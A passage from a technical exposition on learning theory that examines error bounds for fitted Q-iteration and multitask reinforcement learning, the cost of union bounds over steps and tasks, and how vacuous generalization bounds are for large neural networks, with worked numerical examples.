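| 2 | 31 | 1.0 million | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 18 | 111,000 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^124 |

κ is rarely near 1. With J actions, p is at most 1/J, so κ is at least J·λ². Even with two actions, κ falls below 1 only if the discount factor λ is below 0.71.

The recursion leaves out a constant factor C, which also matters because it multiplies κ at every step and so turns κ^(T−t) into (C·κ)^(T−t). The distance argument above already gives C = 4 for a general network class.

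### The theorem for several tasks

The full theorem of Chai and colleagues concerns a target task with n₀ trajectories and K source tasks, with m trajectories in all. Pooling the tasks' data is harder than in ordinary regression because differences in later rewards carry back to earlier steps. In their two-step example, the coefficient of X₁ in the second-step reward is 1.2 in the source task and 1 in the target task. The first-step reward is zero in both tasks, yet the two functions Q₁ differ by 0.2·X₁. Such differences accumulate over many steps.

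Their method therefore computes the regression targets for source trajectories with the target task's network f_(t+1), and multiplies the maximum in each by the ratio of the target task's probability density for s′ to the source task's. The weighted average over the source task's next states then equals the average in the target task, so only the difference in immediate reward remains. At each step, the method fits one network to the pooled data and a second, simpler network to the first network's residuals on the target data, then adds the two to get f_t.

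Let γ₁ be the ratio of smoothness to dimension for the pooled function, γ₂ the larger ratio for the correction, and Ω the mean squared error of the estimated density ratios. Two further constants describe how different the tasks are. The true density ratios are at most Υ, and the distribution of states and actions in the pooled data differs from that in the target task by a factor between η and 1/η. The recursion has the same form as before, with

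α = (J·log n₀/n₀)^(2γ₂/(2γ₂+1)) + (1/η)·(J·log m/m)^(2γ₁/(2γ₁+1)) + (λ²/η)·Ω + u/min(n₀, η·m),

κ = λ²/p + λ²·Υ²/(p·η²).

The theorem bounds e_t by a constant times (T − t)·max{κ, 1}^(T−t)·α. It also multiplies Ω by T², which is unnecessary for the recursion. The printed factor T − t should be T − t + 1, because T − t is zero at the last step, where the error is not zero.

Because Υ is at least 1 and η at most 1, κ is at least 2J·λ². One of their experiments concerns sepsis treatment, with five steps and no discounting. The nine possible actions combine three levels of intravenous fluids with three doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Here κ is at least 18, and α grows by a factor of at least 111,000. With 500 target trajectories, J·log n₀/n₀ is 0.11, so the bound is useless for Q-functions with values of at most 1. The experiment used simulators that they had fitted to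 intensive-care records. Policies learned with source data earned clearly higher rewards than policies learned without it, and their rewards were almost the same with 100 target trajectories as with 500.

The proof also appears to have a gap that affects the benefit of pooling. In the correction step, it must relate the pooled network's error on the n₀ target trajectories to its expected error. It does this using the entropy of the small correction networks, but the pooled network comes from a larger class and depends on the target data through its labels. Using the entropy of the larger class adds a term of order m^(1/(2γ₁+1))/n₀, ignoring J and logarithms. Since m is at least n₀, this term is never smaller than n₀^(−2γ₁/(2γ₁+1)), the rate without any source data. Using fresh target trajectories at every step, and leaving them out of the pool, would avoid the term but leave only n₀/T target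 trajectories for each step.

### When errors grow only polynomially

Chai and colleagues state that the exponential factor is "unavoidable without additional assumptions" and leave the dependence on the horizon as an open problem. An example supports the claim that the factor is unavoidable if the only assumption is that the data include every action often enough. Suppose the recorded decisions choose between two actions with equal probability, and the state records all earlier actions. The only reward is 1, given at the end for one particular sequence of 100 actions. No realistic sample contains that sequence, so every fitted function can be zero. The true Q_t is 1 wherever the first t actions follow the sequence, which has probability 2^(−t) in the data. The mean squared error is therefore 2^(−t), which doubles with every step back, in line with κ = 1/p = 2.

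Stronger assumptions allow a different argument. Let d_t = f_t − U(f_(t+1)) be the fitting error at step t alone. The difference between f_t and Q_t at (s, a) is at most |d_t(s, a)| plus λ times the expected value of the largest difference between f_(t+1) and Q_(t+1) at the next state. Repeating this up to the last step gives

|f_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, a)| ≤ Σ λ^(j−t)·E|d_j(s_j, a_j)|, summed over j from t to T,

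where the trajectory starts at (s, a) and takes the action with the largest error at each later step. Now assume coverage: under every policy, the distribution of (s_j, a_j) has a density at most C times that of the data. Then

√e_t ≤ √C · Σ λ^(j−t)·‖d_j‖.

Without discounting, 100 steps multiply the largest one-step error by at most 100·√C, and its square by at most 10,000·C. The bound no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps because it accounts for the change of distribution only once per fitting error, whereas the recursion multiplies the error by another factor of 1/p at every step back.

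With λ below 1, the sum is at most 1/(1 − λ), even over infinitely many steps, because each Bellman update is a contraction that shrinks earlier errors by the factor λ. Munos and Szepesvári proved bounds of this type for fitted value iteration in 2008, and Fan, Wang, Xie and Yang did so for deep ReLU networks. Choosing actions with an imperfect Q-function introduces another factor of order 1/(1 − λ), so the loss of the resulting policy is of order √C/(1 − λ)² times the one-step error, plus a term that vanishes as the number of iterations grows. The factor 1/(1 − λ)² is 10,000 when λ = 0.99.

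The coverage constant C can itself be exponentially large, as in the example with the secret sequence, where it is 2^100. But if transition densities lie between two positive bounds with ratio Υ, as Chai and colleagues assume, the density of a state after any transition can differ between policies by at most the factor Υ, and C is at most Υ/p at every later step. For a single task, their assumptions therefore imply coverage, and only completeness is missing. When rewards and transition densities vary smoothly with s, averaging over s′ makes U(h) smooth even if h is rough, so approximate completeness is plausible for large networks. The exponential factor may then come from their method of proof and not from the problem. In general, however, a polynomial sample size is impossible to guarantee without completeness, according to a 2021 result by Foster and colleagues that Lee and Ryu cite.

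Evaluating a fixed policy is easier, because an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum. Wang, Qi and Wong (2024), in *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation*, prove that the error in the policy's estimated value is of order T^1.5/√n under coverage and completeness if the Q-functions are smooth enough. The error falls to order T/√n if the density ratio between the policy's behaviour and the data is also smooth. With T = 100 and n = 1,000,000, these rates are 1 and 0.1 before constants, for a value of up to 100. Their estimators are linear combinations of fixed basis functions such as splines. The earlier neural-network bounds they list shrink more slowly with n and grow faster with T than T^1.5.

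Lee and Ryu have no discounting to shrink errors, so they multiply the k-th fit by k/(k+2), which pulls it towards zero. Under coverage, the loss in average reward after I iterations is at most

√C · ( 8·‖Q‖/(I+2) + (2I/3)·(largest one-step error) ),

where Q solves the Bellman equation for average rewards. Errors now grow linearly with the number of iterations. A loss of at most ε takes about 1/ε iterations, each with an error of order ε², and a sample of order 1/ε⁶ if the entropy stays fixed. Subtracting the midpoint of each fitted function's range keeps the functions bounded and reduces the sample size to order 1/ε⁴. These figures assume independent transitions, and their corresponding bound for one long trajectory needs order 1/ε⁸.

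### Replacing the recursion by a single fit

In a problem without a last step, the same Q-function appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so one can look for a network f close to U(f) by minimising the average of (f(s, a) − r − λ·max f(s′, ·))². The mean of this loss is ‖f − U(f)‖² plus the average variance of r + λ·max f(s′, ·) given s and a. That variance depends on f, which biases the minimiser towards functions that vary little between possible next states. In fitted Q-iteration the targets stay fixed during each regression, so their variance does not affect the choice of f.

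Duan, Jin and Li analysed this difference in 2021. If the data contain two independent next states for every state and action, one can remove the variance term, and the Rademacher complexity of the class bounds the excess risk of the ERM. With only one next state, no method works in general without further assumptions. Under completeness, Rademacher complexity again gives a bound for fitted Q-iteration, and local Rademacher complexity gives fast rates.

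Chen and colleagues estimate the distributions of rewards and next states with diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise. They draw the missing next states from the fitted model, then choose the f in a network class that minimises the distance between f and its estimated Bellman update. Their proof requires coverage but not completeness, and no error passes through a chain of fits.

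However, a distribution over next states is harder to estimate than a single function. With q state dimensions, one action dimension and smoothness 2, their bound on the root-mean-square error falls like n^(−2/(2q+5)), up to logarithms, where n counts all the data. Their lower bound, which holds for every method, is of order n^(−2/(q+5)). For q = 3 and a million data points, the two bounds are 0.08 and 0.03 before constants, and it is unknown which is closer to the truth. In *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Jiao and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to problems that also reward randomness in the choice of actions, where a smooth average of exponentials replaces the maximum.

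## What union bounds over time steps and tasks cost

The recursion e_t ≤ α + κ·e_(t+1) carries the error of the last step back to the first, so even a bound on the first step alone requires all T fits to meet their own bounds on the same sample. Ensuring this with a union bound over steps usually adds very little to the error bound, but the factor κ can make the error itself grow exponentially with the horizon.

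### Counting the events

At every step, Chai and colleagues fit a pooled network and then a correction. The pooled fit relies on three events. The noise lemma has to hold, and the norm comparison has to hold both for the maxima in the targets and for the step from the network's error on the sample to its expected error. The correction relies on the same three events for the target data, plus a fourth for the pooled network's error on the target trajectories. Each event fails with probability at most exp(−u), so all seven hold at all T steps with probability at least

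1 − 7T·exp(−u).

The statement of one lemma in the paper has exp(−4t) instead of 4·exp(−u), but the lemma's proof and the final theorem use the correct count.

For a single step, u = log(7/0.05) = 4.94 gives 95% confidence. If u stays at 4.94, every further step adds 0.05 to the bound on the failure probability, which reaches 1 at T = 20, and from there on the theorem guarantees nothing. To keep 95% confidence over all T steps, u has to be log(7T/0.05), which is 11.85 at T = 1,000. The error bound contains u/n, so with a million trajectories the increase of 6.9 in u adds 0.000007 to the error bound, ignoring constant factors.

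The method also needs density ratios, and estimating them separately for each task and time step adds events to the union bound. The table gives the value of u needed for 95% confidence in the sepsis experiment (T = 5, K = 1) and in a much larger problem.

| What the bound covers | Failure probability | u at T = 5, K = 1 | u at T = 1,000, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-functions, for given density-ratio errors | 7T·exp(−u) | 6.55 | 11.85 |
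| Density ratios, each task alone | 2T(K+1)·exp(−u) | 5.99 | 14.53 |
| Density ratios, with transfer between tasks | 3T(K+1)·exp(−u) | 6.40 | 14.93 |
| Q-functions and ratios, each task alone | (2K+9)T·exp(−u) | 7.00 | 14.60 |
| Q-functions and ratios, with transfer | (3K+10)T·exp(−u) | 7.17 | 14.98 |

The last two rows are corrected counts. Chai and colleagues combine their results in two corollaries, but the stated probabilities cover only the density-ratio events, not the 7T events for the Q-functions. For K = 1 without transfer, the count should be 11T instead of 4T. Raising u by log(11/4), about 1.01, restores the stated probability. The corollary is nontrivial only if u exceeds log 4, about 1.39, so the increase multiplies u by at most 1.73, a factor that the unspecified constant in the bound can absorb.

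The proof for separate tasks contains a similar slip. Its last line has T(K+1) events, but each step needs K + 1 density estimates and K norm comparisons, so the correct count is (2K+1)T, which the theorem's 2T(K+1) covers. Fixed factors such as 2 or 7 hardly matter because a larger constant in the bound can always absorb them, but T and K must appear explicitly because they can grow with the problem.

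### A third of a weight

The union bound over steps and the union bound over a cover combine in one logarithm. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) shows this clearly. For a horizon H and a cover with N members, the proof gives each member a failure probability of δ/(5HN), takes a union over the cover, and then takes another over 5H events. Each member therefore has to meet its bound at a confidence that costs

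log(5HN/δ) = log N + log(5H) + log(1/δ).

In that paper, the bound on log N is of order d³H up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. With d = 10 and H = 100, d³H is 100,000, while log(5H) is about 6.2.

In the running example, 1,000 steps and 51 tasks make 51,000 fits, so the union bound adds log 51,000 ≈ 10.8 nats to the entropy term. The entropy at ε = 0.01 is 961,000 nats, or 30.5 nats per weight, so the union bound adds about a third as much as one weight does. At n = 1,000,000, it raises the single-cover bound of 0.71 by 0.000004.

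### Small classes and short samples

The union bound has a larger relative effect when the covering entropy, log N, is small. Suppose we test each of the 51,000 trained networks on 10,000 held-out points. Each network is now a fixed function, so log N is zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.014 for one network, and a union bound over all of them increases it to 0.027. Getting back to 0.014 takes about four times as many points per network.

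Short samples have a similar effect, because the confidence term is u divided by the sample size. For separately estimated density ratios, Chai and colleagues state this term as

u / min(n₀, m/K),

where n₀ is the number of target trajectories and m the total number. (The proof produces u/(η·n₀) for the target data, so the printed form treats the constant η, which measures how much the tasks' data differ, as fixed.) With 50 source tasks and about 100 trajectories for every task, the term is 0.076 for one step and 0.145 for 1,000 steps. The main error term (log n₀/n₀)^(2/3), for a ratio of smoothness to dimension of 1, is 0.13. The union bound over steps thus turns a smaller term into the larger of the two.

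The ratio m/K, the average number of trajectories per task, appears because the theorem averages the error over all source transitions. A task with n_k trajectories has a confidence term of u/n_k and a weight of n_k/m, so it contributes u/m to the average regardless of n_k. If 49 tasks have 1,000 trajectories each, one has 20, and u = 14.5, the averaged term is 0.015, but the term for the small task alone is 0.73.

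### Heavy tails

The logarithm of T comes from the exponential tail. If the noise is known only to have variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that an average of n values is off by more than t by σ²/(n·t²). Setting this to δ/T gives

t = σ·sqrt( T / (n·δ) ),

so the deviation grows like √T. The table compares the two cases for σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Averages to bound at once | Sub-Gaussian noise | Variance only |
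|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.4 |
| 51,000 | 0.054 | 10 |

This is not just a weakness of Chebyshev's inequality, as the following example shows. The noise is 14,142 or −14,142 with a total probability of 5 in a billion, and zero otherwise, so its variance is 1. In 1,000 independent samples of 10,000 values each, at least one nonzero value appears with probability about 0.05, and it shifts its sample's average by 1.4. If the noise has a finite p-th moment, Markov's inequality gives a deviation bound that grows as T^(1/p) with the number of steps T, so for p = 10, going from one step to 1,000 only roughly doubles the bound.

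A union over coordinates has the same problem. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) bounds the probability that one coordinate of a noise vector exceeds ε by a multiple of 1/ε², and a union over d coordinates multiplies this bound by d. The argument assumes that a vector longer than ε has a coordinate above ε, which is false for (0.8, 0.8) and ε = 1. With the correct threshold ε/√d, the union bound gives a deviation that grows like d. Summing the variances of the coordinates gives a deviation that grows like √d, without a union bound.

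Using a median of block averages restores the logarithm. This estimator splits the 10,000 values at each step into 80 blocks of 125 and takes the median of the 80 block averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within 0.18 of the mean with probability at least ¾. The median can be off by more than 0.18 only if at least 40 block averages are, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of that is at most exp(−10). Over 1,000 steps these failure probabilities add up to about 0.045, so with probability at least 0.95 all the medians are within 0.18 of their means. The corresponding bound for plain averages is 1.4. ERM with squared loss uses plain averages, so it doesn't get this benefit unless one changes the loss or the averaging.

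### The average task and every task

A bound on the average error over tasks needs no union bound over tasks. For 51 tasks, each with one fixed network and 10,000 held-out points, Hoeffding's inequality applied to all 510,000 points bounds the average deviation by 0.0019. A union bound that covers every task at once gives 0.020, which is about ten times as large. Most of the gap comes from pooling the data, since the bound for a single task is 0.014 even without the union bound.

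The two guarantees also differ for someone who cares about one particular task. An average excess risk of 0.01 over 51 tasks can mean 0.51 on one task and zero on the other fifty. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of the tasks can have ten times the average or more, but we can't tell from the bound which ones. The difference could matter a good deal to a hospital that pools data from many patient groups.

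Multitask reinforcement learning usually considers the average over tasks. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays K + 1 contextual bandits at the same time. In each round of each task, the agent sees a context, chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. Regret is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action. The theorem bounds the sum of the regrets over all tasks, so most of the regret could come from a single task.

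### Covering a shared representation once

Related tasks can save far more through the cover than the union bound over tasks costs. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Provable General Function Class Representation Learning in Multitask Bandits and MDPs*, introduced what they call a multihead function class. All tasks share a representation φ, which turns the input into q features, and each task has its own head, a vector of q weights that combines the features into a prediction. A cover then needs one centre for the representation and one for each head, so the entropies add up to

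log N(Φ) + (K+1)·(entropy of one head),

where Φ is the class of possible representations. Separate networks need K + 1 times the entropy of the representation as well.

In the running example, the four hidden layers form the representation, which has 31,400 parameters, and the output layer is a head with 101 parameters. For 51 tasks, separate networks have a total entropy of 49 million nats. If the tasks share the representation and each has its own head, there are 31,400 + 51 × 101 = 36,551 parameters, and the total entropy is 1.11 million nats, or about 22,000 per task. The union bound over the 51 tasks adds 3.9 nats.

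The bandit algorithm of the 2025 paper by Lu and colleagues uses this directly. It keeps a confidence set of all multihead functions whose predictions at past inputs are close enough to the best fit, and chooses the actions that look best under the most optimistic function in the set. The squared width of the set is of order (K+1)·q + log N(Φ). After T rounds, the regret per task, averaged over tasks, is at most of order

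sqrt( d·T·( q + log N(Φ)/(K+1) ) ),

up to logarithms. Here d is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of inputs at which the earlier values of a function never pin down the next one. For linear functions of d inputs it is about d.

With more tasks, the representation contributes less to this bound, but q remains because the learner must still fit a separate head for each task. Lu and colleagues also prove that, for some hard problems, learning the tasks separately leads to regret of order d·√T per task. For example, linear representations have log N(Φ) of about d·q. With d = 1,000 and q = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, separate learning has a regret of 1,000·√T per task. The bound for shared learning is 1,005·√T with ten tasks, 454·√T with 51, and close to 100·√T with very many. The shared-learning bound is therefore lower only when there are more tasks than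 features.

The union bound over rounds hardly matters in this proof. It gives the total noise up to each round a failure probability of δ/T, but the resulting log T is multiplied by a tiny covering radius. The proof takes no such union for the part of the noise that the features can fit, although this event changes from round to round too. Including it would add log T next to log N(Φ). (The actions also depend on earlier noise, which calls for a concentration inequality that allows for such dependence.)

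For a new task, the representation can come from the old ones. Lu, Huang and Du (2021), in *On the Power of Multitask Representation Learning in Linear MDP*, study K source tasks with N samples each and a new task with n samples. With horizon T, the loss of the learned policy is at most of order

T²·sqrt( C²·ρ·q/(N·K) + ρ·q/n ),

up to logarithms, where C measures the complexity of the representation class and ρ is large if the new task's data rarely activate some feature. The pooled source data pay for the representation, and the new task's own sample only has to pay for the head. In the linear case with D input dimensions, the sample that the new task needs falls from order D²q² to order q², provided that the sampling activates every feature well. For D = 100 and q = 5, that is from 250,000 to 25 before constants. The source tasks have to be diverse enough to use all the features, and the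 agent must be able to query any state and action in a simulator.

### Working with expectations, or with independence

Expectations add up without a union bound. Suppose that all Q-functions and networks take values in [−1, 1], so that a squared error never exceeds 4. If one of the seven events at step t fails, we can use 4 as the bound for that step. With α₀ for the part of α that doesn't contain u, this gives

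E[e_t] ≤ C·(α₀ + u/n) + κ·E[e_(t+1)] + 28·exp(−u).

Setting u = log n makes the last term 28/n for any horizon, so the number of steps affects the bound only through the recursion. This works well for bounding the expected error but poorly for a confidence statement, because Markov's inequality multiplies the whole bound by 20 to give 95% confidence at one step. For 95% confidence at all of 1,000 steps at once, it multiplies the bound by 20,000, whereas a union bound over those steps adds 6.9/n.

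Assuming that failures are independent barely improves on the union bound. If each of 1,000 steps fails independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability (1−p)^1000, which is 0.95 at p = 0.0000513. The union bound requires p = 0.00005 for the same guarantee, so independence lowers u by only 0.03. The improvement would be large only if nearly all the failures occurred on the same few samples, which is hard to prove.

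In a recursion, the bound at one step may also require the bounds at earlier steps to hold. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) therefore splits the event that some step fails according to which step fails first. These cases are disjoint, so their probabilities add exactly. The sum is about as large as before, but each term can be bounded assuming that all earlier steps succeeded.

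### Dividing the failure probability unevenly

Nothing forces us to give every step the same share of δ. In the recursion, the confidence term of step t reaches the first step with weight κ^(t−1). To minimise the total, each step should get a share of δ in proportion to its weight. If p_t is the share of step t, the weighted average of u is then

log(7/δ) − Σ p_t·log p_t.

The sum, including its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and it replaces log T. At κ = 1 all shares are equal, so the entropy is log T. The entropy is 3.3 at κ = 0.9 for any long horizon, and 1.4 at κ = 2. For 1,000 steps, the average u falls from 11.85 to 8.2 at κ = 0.9 and to 6.3 at κ = 2. The saving applies only to the bound for the first step, because steps with a small share have weaker guarantees of their own.

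A union bound over infinitely many events must assign them unequal failure probabilities. *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) indexes its events by two counters and chooses failure probabilities that shrink fast enough for their double sum to be below δ/8. The total failure probability is at most half of that sum plus two further terms, δ/8 and δ/16, so it is below δ/4.

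### One network for all times

Another idea is to fit a single network that takes time as an additional input. In diffusion models, for example, one network receives a noisy sample and a time, which indicates the noise level, and estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density. Since there is only one fit, no union bound over steps is needed.

In the running example, however, the extra input adds 100 weights to the first layer, or about 3,050 nats, to avoid a union bound that adds 6.9 nats for 1,000 steps. A network that has to represent a different function at each time will often need to be larger anyway. The case for such a network depends on how much the data from one time help to estimate the function at neighbouring times.

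The guarantee is also weaker because training minimises a loss averaged over times, and the error at one time can be up to T times the average. Backward induction has to fit the Q-functions one at a time, because each fit supplies the labels for the next. The transition densities don't depend on each other in this way, so a single network could estimate them for all steps. Chai and colleagues use the largest density-ratio error over the steps in their bound, but when κ is at most 1, the recursion requires no more than a bound on the sum of these errors, which follows from a bound on their average.

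### Times that resemble each other

If the functions change slowly, the bounds at neighbouring times fail on nearly the same samples, and we can cover the time axis as we covered the class. Suppose someone saves a million checkpoints of a network during training and tests them all on the same 10,000 held-out points, and the loss at any point changes by at most one millionth between consecutive checkpoints. Then the loss at every checkpoint is within 0.0005 of the loss at one of 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. A million separate bounds have a half-width of 0.030. Bounds for only the 1,000 checkpoints have a half-width of 0.023, and adding a rounding error of 0.001 gives 0.024 for the whole run. Chaining would use a sequence of progressively finer time grids instead of one.

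This doesn't help with backward fitting. Each step has its own states and rewards, so the noise is new at every step even if the Q-functions hardly change.

### When the number of steps is not known in advance

If data keep arriving and the stopping time isn't fixed in advance, the bound has to hold at every sample size n simultaneously. A simple way to ensure this is to give the bound at sample size n a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²), since these probabilities sum to δ. This adds about 2 log n to the log(1/δ) term in the bound.

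Grouping the sample sizes into blocks from 2^j to 2^(j+1) loosens the bound less. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for the largest partial sum up to a given size, so each block needs only one event. Block j gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²(j+1)²), and since j is about log₂ n, this adds about 2·log log n to the log(1/δ) term. For a single function at n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the half-widths are as follows.

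| Guarantee | Half-width |
|---|---|
| At this n only | 0.0014 |
| At every n, by blocks | 0.0023 |
| At every n, one event for each n | 0.0040 |

By the law of the iterated logarithm, an average of n independent values deviates from its mean by about σ·sqrt(2·log log n/n) infinitely often as n grows, so a bound that holds at every n simultaneously cannot shrink faster than sqrt(log log n/n).

The same technique works for an unknown variance. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Freedman's inequality, a version of Bernstein's inequality for dependent data, to K episodes of H steps, with a failure probability of 2δ·log₂(KH). For a million total steps, log₂(KH) is about 20, which adds 3.0 to log(1/δ), whereas a union bound over individual steps would add 13.8.

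For iterative algorithms, *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound that holds for every n with one overall failure probability. The proof starts from a crude bound that grows like a power of n and sharpens it by applying the same lemma a fixed number of times. Each application adds one failure probability, which doesn't depend on how long the algorithm runs. Covering every n adds a term of order log n to the lemma's bound, which is more than the log log n of the block argument.

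## How large the bounds are for networks in use

A bound on the expected loss is vacuous if one could guarantee as much without any data. For a loss in [0,1], every bound of 1 or more is vacuous. A stricter standard is random guessing, which has an error rate of 90% with ten equally common classes. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold for them at log₂ V bits per token, the loss of a model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. For 50,000 tokens this is 15.6 bits.

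### More parameters than sample points

If each of S parameters takes b bits, the finite-class bound on Δ is about sqrt(0.35·b·S/n). With as many parameters as sample points, the bound is 3.3 at 32 bits per parameter, 1.2 at 4 bits and 0.59 at 1 bit. A sharper inequality doesn't make the one-bit bound useful. A network with error rate R labels all n points correctly with probability (1−R)^n, so a union bound over 2^n networks rules out only error rates above about one half, the error rate of a coin flip.

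Networks in use are often well past this point. ResNet-110, an image classifier, has 1.7 million parameters and is usually trained on the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. Counting the versions of the network with 32-bit parameters gives a bound of about 20, and even one bit per parameter would give 3.5. The running example needed about 48 million sample points, though it has fewer than 32,000 weights.

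### Measured values of norm-based and spectrum-based bounds

Li and Xu computed several complexity measures for two groups of trained networks. The first group is fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each has nine hidden layers. The first two have 2,048 units each, and the other seven all have the same width, which varies between networks from 64 to 4,096. The second group is ResNets with 20 to 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10.

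The Riemannian Dimension is a sum with one term for each weight matrix. Up to logarithms, each term is the effective rank of the matrix's inputs multiplied by the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. The effective rank is the number of directions in which the inputs vary noticeably over the sample. In the widest MNIST network, the inputs to the last seven matrices vary noticeably in only 12 to 59 of 4,096 directions. The bound on the gap between test and training error is of order sqrt(Riemannian Dimension/n), where n is the sample size. The table applies this formula to the published values and leaves out constants.

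| Network | Parameters | Measured gap | From the VC-dimension bound | From the Riemannian Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 0.021 | 124 | 33 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 million | 0.019 | 150 | 30 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 0.021 | 596 | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 0.075 | 37 | 13 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 0.064 | 114 | 10 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 0.058 | 233 | 7.2 |

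All of these values are vacuous, the smallest by a factor of seven. The spectral-norm complexity of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is far larger on the MNIST networks, at 2 × 10^15 or more.

Between ResNet-20 and ResNet-110, the Riemannian Dimension falls from 8.8 million to 2.6 million as the measured gap shrinks, while the VC-dimension bound grows 40-fold. This trend is more encouraging than the measure's size. For ResNet-20, counting 32-bit networks gives 6.0 million nats, which is less than the Riemannian Dimension's 8.8 million. The full bound also adds the resolution at which one measures the effective ranks. Computing the measure from the sample alone requires that the features on new data vary little outside the directions seen in training, a condition that Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

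The papers on the two other recent spectrum-based bounds do not give usable absolute values. Ledent and colleagues plot their bounds without constants or logarithms. They trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, and varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000. Between widths 300 and 700, the test error stayed roughly constant, and so did their bounds for moderate values of the index p, while a parameter-counting bound grew in proportion to the width. Their bounds rose again above width 800. Sakai and Imaizumi compare only growth rates for their transformer bounds and expect the absolute values to be vacuous.

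### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, Zhang and co-authors trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. The networks still reached zero training error, but their test error was 90%, the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, one of these architectures classified 86% to 89% of test images correctly.

This gives Δ a lower bound that no better cover can remove. If the 50,000 images are split into two halves and the class can fit any labels, it contains a network that makes no errors on the first half and only errors on the second. The gaps between its expected loss and its average losses on the two halves, 0 and 1, add up to at least 1. Both halves are samples of 25,000 from the same distribution, so the mean of Δ at that sample size is at least ½.

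The theorems on rates avoid this objection because they assume a network sized to suit the sample. For a function of one variable with bounded slope and a million sample points, balancing approximation and estimation error gave a width times depth of about 6.5. A network that small can't fit a million random labels. However, these theorems don't cover ResNet-110.

For large networks, the natural response is to use a bound with a separate complexity for each function, such as Li and Xu's or the compression bounds below. The complexity can then be large for a network that has memorised random labels and small for one that has learned a simple rule.

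### When even the good networks have no uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that a uniform bound can fail even when the class is restricted to the functions that training returns. A simplified version of their linear example follows.

Labels are 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input coordinate is 0.0224 times the label, and the other 100,000 are independent normal noise whose squares add up to about 1. Training multiplies each of n = 1,000 inputs by its label and uses the sum as the weight vector w, which amounts to one step of gradient descent from zero on a linear loss. On a new point, the label times w·x has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, so w almost never makes an error.

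Reversing the sign of the noise in every training point gives another sample, exactly as likely as the first. On this sample, the label times w·x falls to about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so w gets all 1,000 points wrong. Training on the reversed sample would produce a different, equally good classifier, but w is still in the reduced class because training can return it, and its gap on this sample is almost 1. So Δ is almost 1 on nearly every sample, even though every function in the reduced class predicts almost perfectly.

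In this example the average loss is far above the expected loss. An upper bound on the expected loss needs only the supremum of R(f) − Rₙ(f), which is close to zero here, so the objection does not rule out a useful one-sided bound in principle. But the usual proof bounds this supremum by 2·Rad, which is about 1. For almost every pattern of random signs, reversing the noise at the points with a positive sign gives a training sample whose classifier errs on the original sample at exactly those points, so Rad is about 0.5. Localisation doesn't help, because it works by discarding poor predictors and this class has none.

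Nagarajan and Kolter measured networks trained on MNIST samples of increasing size n. The weight norms grew fast enough with n that several norm-based bounds increased while the test error fell. A factor of 1/√n in a theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the computed bound shrinks with more data.

### Charging each network for its description

The bounds that do give useful numbers for large networks are also union bounds, but over a list of networks with unequal shares of the failure probability. Before seeing the sample, choose a weight P(h) for every network h on a countable list, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Allow the bound for h to fail with probability δ·P(h). The total is at most δ, and by the one-sided Hoeffding inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h on the list satisfies

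R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + sqrt( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With equal weights on M networks, the bound reduces to the finite-class bound. Compression bounds give each network h the weight P(h) = 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits in a code for h. The code must be prefix-free (no codeword is the beginning of another), which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. Each bit adds 0.69 nats to the ln(1/P(h)) term in the bound. The bound applies to the compressed network itself, so it needs no covering radius.

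PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to networks drawn at random from a distribution Q that may depend on the sample. They replace log(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P, which measures how far Q is from P. If Q puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence equals log(1/P(h)). Li and Xu's bounds use the weight of a ball around h instead of P(h), so they also cover uncountable classes.

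Compression gives a small bound for the linear example. Rounding every weight to the nearest even number changes the first from 22.4 to 22 and sets the 100,000 noise weights, which have a standard deviation of 0.1, to zero. A code of about 40 bits can describe the rounded classifier. This classifier makes no training errors, so the bound for zero training error, (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/n, applies and equals 0.03 at δ = 0.05.

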